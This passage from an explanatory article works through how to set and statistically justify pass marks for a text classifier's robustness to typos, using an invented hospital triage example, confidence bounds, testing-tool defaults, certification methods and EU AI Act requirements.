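In the invented test of 1,000 messages, typos led to 8 more misses and 8 fewer false alarms. If a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1, the added cost is (8 × 50 − 8 × 1) ÷ 1,000, or 0.392 per message.

Suppose the hospital will tolerate an increase in errors equivalent to at most 0.05 false alarms per message. If a false alarm takes a nurse one minute, this is three seconds per message, or 50 minutes per 1,000 messages. One miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, so if the number of false alarms does not change, the hospital can accept one net new miss per 1,000 messages, which is 1% of the 100 urgent ones. The classifier had eight net new misses, so it fails.

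For a different mix of messages, the formula is

largest acceptable rise in the miss rate = tolerance ÷ (share of urgent messages × C_M)

If only 2% of messages were urgent, the limit would be 5% instead of 1%. The formula allows a higher miss rate when urgent messages are rarer because the tolerance is set per message, urgent or not. A hospital that finds this unacceptable can set its tolerance per urgent message instead.

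The figure of 0.05 is a judgment. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) adapt the financial industry's risk rules to language models. They start with the possible harms of a particular use and the risk tolerance of the people responsible for it. One way to measure that tolerance is to give those people hypothetical trade-offs and fit a curve to their choices. A questionnaire is simpler, but according to the paper, recent research has found limitations in that approach.

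### How often real messages contain typos

The test put typos in every message, but many real messages have none. If 30% of the hospital's messages contain typos like those in the test, the added cost averages 0.3 × 0.392, or about 0.118 per message, across all its mail, which is still more than twice the tolerance. Equivalently, the hospital can divide the tolerance by 0.3, which gives a limit of 0.167 per misspelt message, or about three net new misses per 1,000 such messages.

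Urgent and routine messages may need separate estimates of the share with typos, since a patient in pain may type worse than one who wants a refill. If 60% of urgent messages and 30% of routine ones contain typos, the added cost is (0.6 × 8 × 50 − 0.3 × 8 × 1) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.238. Using 30% for both would give about half that. A sample of real messages can provide both shares, as long as typos are about as frequent within the test messages that contain them as within patients' own.

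Weighting can also make the pass mark far too lenient. If only 5% of messages contained typos, the tolerance per misspelt message would be 1.0, and the classifier could miss an additional one in five urgent messages from patients who misspell and still pass. Flagging every misspelt message costs 0.9 per message. The classifier's errors already cost 0.295 per message on clean text, so if typos add more than 0.605, flagging every misspelt message costs less than using the classifier on them. The hospital should therefore set a limit for misspelt messages alone as well as for all its mail.

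### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

Under a single limit on total error cost, fewer false alarms can offset new misses. Suppose typos make a threat detector on a large platform raise 1,000 fewer false alarms and miss 20 more threats. If a miss counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, the total cost doesn't change. Moderators save time, but 20 more people may be in danger. Setting separate limits for misses and false alarms prevents one from offsetting the other.

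Sarmah and colleagues likewise want the discussion of risk to end with separate acceptable percentages for false positives and false negatives. Anthropic similarly advises developers testing AI models to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance, according to Business Standard.

The hospital can still set both limits from one error-cost budget. If it allows new false alarms on 2% of routine messages, these use 0.018 of the 0.05 budgeted per message. That leaves 0.032 for misses, so the limit on new misses falls from 1% of urgent messages to 0.64%.

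The limit on misses should apply to all nine new misses in the example, without subtracting the miss that typos corrected, because that miss involved a different patient. The net increase can't exceed the number of new misses, so a classifier that meets this stricter limit also stays within the budget for misses.

Sarmah and colleagues translate a tolerance for 5% hallucinated answers into a 95% confidence level, but these are different quantities. A hospital needs to set both a limit on how often typos may cause a miss and how confident it wants to be that the true rate is below that limit.

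### How many pairs the test needs

In the example, the classifier caught 95 urgent messages without typos but missed 9 of them once typos were added. That is a rate of 9.5%, though another sample of messages would have given a somewhat different figure. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 17%. The whole interval is above 1%, so there is little doubt that the classifier fails.

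It takes more messages to show that a classifier passes. If the true rate of new misses is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 pairs and a true rate of 3.1%, that chance is still 5%. So even if none of the 95 had flipped, the true rate could still have been three times the limit, and the hospital could not have passed any classifier on this test.

If n pairs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small rates, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 urgent pairs with no new misses. Only messages that the classifier caught on clean text count toward the 300. If 10% of messages are urgent and the classifier catches 95% of those, the tester would need to label about 3,160 messages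 from ordinary traffic, or find urgent ones some other way.

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good classifiers. The table gives larger tests that allow a few failures. In each, a classifier with a true failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| New misses allowed | Urgent pairs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
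|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 475 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 775 | 46% | 99% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who sees one failure in 300 pairs and then adds 175 more, hoping for no others, gives the classifier a second chance to pass, so the 5% limit no longer holds.

Published tests are often too small to establish a low miss rate. When Bassani and Sanchez tested Granite Guardian 3 2B on misspelt versions of 100 dangerous requests, it missed none. Its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, even for requests as blatant as those.

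### Ten variants are not ten tests

The 300 pairs must be independent, so ten variants of each of 30 urgent messages don't meet the requirement. Variants of one message tend to succeed or fail together. If a message scores 0.99 on clean text, all ten of its variants will probably stay above the threshold, and the last nine add little information about other patients' messages.

In the extreme case, a message flips on all its variants or on none. The 300 pairs are then worth only 30, and a perfect result leaves open a rate of 9.5%. For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of pairs by

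1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of variants per message and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same message. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 300 pairs are worth about 55, which leaves open a rate of roughly 5%.

Testing more variants of each message still helps find messages that flip only occasionally. If a tester makes ten variants of each of 300 urgent messages and none of the 3,000 variants becomes a miss, the result supports the stronger claim that fewer than 1% of such messages would flip on any of ten variants. The number of original messages, not variants, determines that confidence limit.

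Some testing tools start from very few original texts. ValidMind's documentation describes a robustness test for prompts that generates ten inputs per prompt by default. IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* samples five records from the test data by default and alters each in several ways, including typos and paraphrases. Users can raise this sample size, but even a perfect result on five records is compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

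### Pass marks in studies and software

Bassani and Sanchez called a rise of up to 0.01 in the miss rate or the false-alarm rate negligible, a larger rise below 0.10 moderate, and a rise of 0.10 or more severe. They considered this fixed scale strict, given how much AI systems rely on guard models.

Testing software usually limits the share of decisions that may change. The invariance test in Giskard, an open-source testing tool, has a default threshold of 0.5, so a classifier passes if more than half its decisions stay the same (*Metamorphic tests*). Giskard can also scan a model for weaknesses and generate tests from the results. In a 2024 example, *Twitter sentiment analysis using RoBERTa model*, the generated tests were much stricter and required more than 95% of decisions to stay the same.

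LangTest, from John Snow Labs, checks whether the share of test cases that pass reaches a minimum, which the user can set. The company's *Robustness Testing of LLM Models Using LangTest in Databricks* sets the minimum at 80% for typos in medical questions, although the default for tests without their own setting is 100%. A sample report on the company's product page sets it at 65% for typos. These examples illustrate how to use the tool, but a hurried user may well copy their minimums.

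The table applies these marks to the invented triage test. It treats every flip as a failed case in LangTest.

| Pass mark | Most that it allows in 1,000 messages | Result for the triage classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost of at most 0.05 | 1 net new miss, if false alarms do not change | Fails, with an added cost of 0.392 |
| "Negligible" on the Joint Research Centre's scale | 1 more miss and 9 more false alarms | Rise in misses is "moderate" |
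| Giskard, tests generated by the scan | 49 flips | Passes, with 42 flips |
| LangTest, medical example | 200 flips | Passes |
| LangTest, product page | 350 flips | Passes |
| Giskard, default of the invariance test | 499 flips | Passes |

The classifier passes all four software marks even though typos add almost eight times the cost that the hospital will tolerate.

A limit on total flips gives new misses and new false alarms equal weight, which implies a cost ratio of 1. It also counts flips that correct an error as failures, which no cost ratio can justify. Under the strictest software mark in the table, all 49 permitted flips could be new misses. At a cost of 50 per miss, they would add an average of 2.45 to the error cost per message, which is 49 times the hospital's tolerance.

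The Joint Research Centre's scale applies the same bands to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so the ratio it implies depends on how common dangerous texts are. In a test set that is half dangerous, a rise of one percentage point in either rate adds the same number of errors, so the implied ratio is 1. In the hospital's mail, a one-point rise in the miss rate adds one miss per 1,000 messages, and a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds nine false alarms. Treating the two rises as equally serious implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

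For a guard model that receives one dangerous request in 100, the same reasoning shows that a one-point rise in misses and a one-point rise in false alarms do equal harm when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the company considers a miss only 50 times as bad, the rise in false alarms does about twice as much harm as the rise in misses. For the hospital, with the same ratio of 50, the rise in misses does more than five times as much harm as the rise in false alarms, so no fixed scale of percentage points can suit both.

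Severity labels have the same weakness. In *Report for distilbert/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, an automated account called giskard-bot reports that typos changed 104 of a sentiment classifier's 800 predictions (13.0%) and labels the problem "major". The same rate could be a nuisance in a program that sorts film reviews but a disaster in one that sorts emergency messages. Giskard's *Tabular & NLP Detectors* defines this rate as the share of samples whose prediction changed, so the rate doesn't depend on which errors those changes caused.

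H2O Eval Studio lets users set the threshold for each metric, according to its manual page *Perturbations*. The page gives no limit on how many flips are acceptable.

These marks also don't depend on sample size. In Giskard's Twitter example, typos changed 72 of 481 predictions. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 18%, so the flip rate is clearly above a limit of 5%. Another test in the same run, which swapped religious terms, had only 18 tweets, so the model can pass the 95% mark only if no prediction changes. A model that flips on 10% of such tweets would pass about 15% of the time, and one that flips on 1% would fail about 17% of the time.

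### Sampling, search and proof

All these calculations apply to random sampling, in which a program adds typos at random to a representative set of messages. This sampling estimates how often ordinary typos change a decision, the rate used in the cost formula. Even if that rate is low, a rare typo could still make the classifier miss an obvious emergency.

A worst-case search looks for a typo that flips the classifier's decision. It tries many variants of one message, using the classifier's responses to choose what to try next. If it finds one, the tester still doesn't know how often people would type it. If it finds nothing, a longer search might still succeed. Search results therefore don't belong in the cost formula for accidental typos. They matter more for guard models, because some users may deliberately look for a wording that passes.

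Certification is a mathematical proof that no change within a defined set can alter the decision on a particular message. If the set is very small, the tester can prove this by trying every change. The message "Chest tightness since this morning, should I go to the ER?" has 34 variants with one swap of adjacent letters inside a word. If a classifier with no random element flags all of them, the decision on this message is certified for single swaps. If every word may contain up to one swap, there are 806,400 versions, including the original, and trying every version becomes impractical for a large test set.

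Certification methods avoid this by calculating a limit on how far the score can fall. Take a classifier that adds up a weight for each word and flags the message if the total is at least 0. Suppose the total is 2.0, with 1.2 from "tightness" and 0.9 from "chest", and a misspelt word contributes nothing. If no other word has a larger weight, misspelling one word can lower the total to no less than 0.8, so it can't change the decision. Misspelling both "tightness" and "chest" lowers the total to −0.1, and the message is no longer flagged.

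For a neural network, the calculation has to follow the possible changes through every layer, and it often overestimates their effect. A message may be stable even if the method can't certify it. The proof also applies only to the defined changes, so a certificate for swaps doesn't cover a missing letter. It shows that the decision stays the same under those changes, but the decision may still be wrong.

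### Standards and law

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which include certification. Neither part sets an acceptable flip rate, and the developer still has to decide which property to test and what result is good enough.

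Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no numerical limit. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people, which would include typing errors. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

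Article 9 comes closer to requiring a pass mark. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A limit of 1% on new misses, with 95% confidence, could be one such threshold. A provider that kept a testing tool's default would struggle to explain why that number suited a hospital.

The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Whether sorting ordinary portal messages also counts depends on the system's purpose, and guard models are not listed as a category. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage,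 and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

### What a test report should state

A reader who wants to check a pass mark, or apply a different one, needs the following information:

- The classifier's version, decision threshold and other settings, and what happens to a text after each decision.
- Where the original texts came from, how many were dangerous or urgent, and who decided that.
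- The typo program, its operations, the number of errors per text, the random seed and the number of variants per original. The report should also give the number of texts that the program left unchanged.
- How the tester checked that the correct decision stayed the same, and how many pairs were invalid or impossible to judge.
- The number of decisions that changed in the control run on identical text.
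- New misses, new false alarms, correcting flips and stable errors as counts, with dangerous and harmless texts in separate columns.
- Confidence intervals based on the number of independent originals.
- Whether the variants came from random sampling or a search, and, for any certificate, exactly which changes it covers.
- The assumed costs of a miss and a false alarm, the share of real texts that contain such typos, and the source of each figure.
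- The pass marks for misses and false alarms, who chose them, and the date on which they did so.
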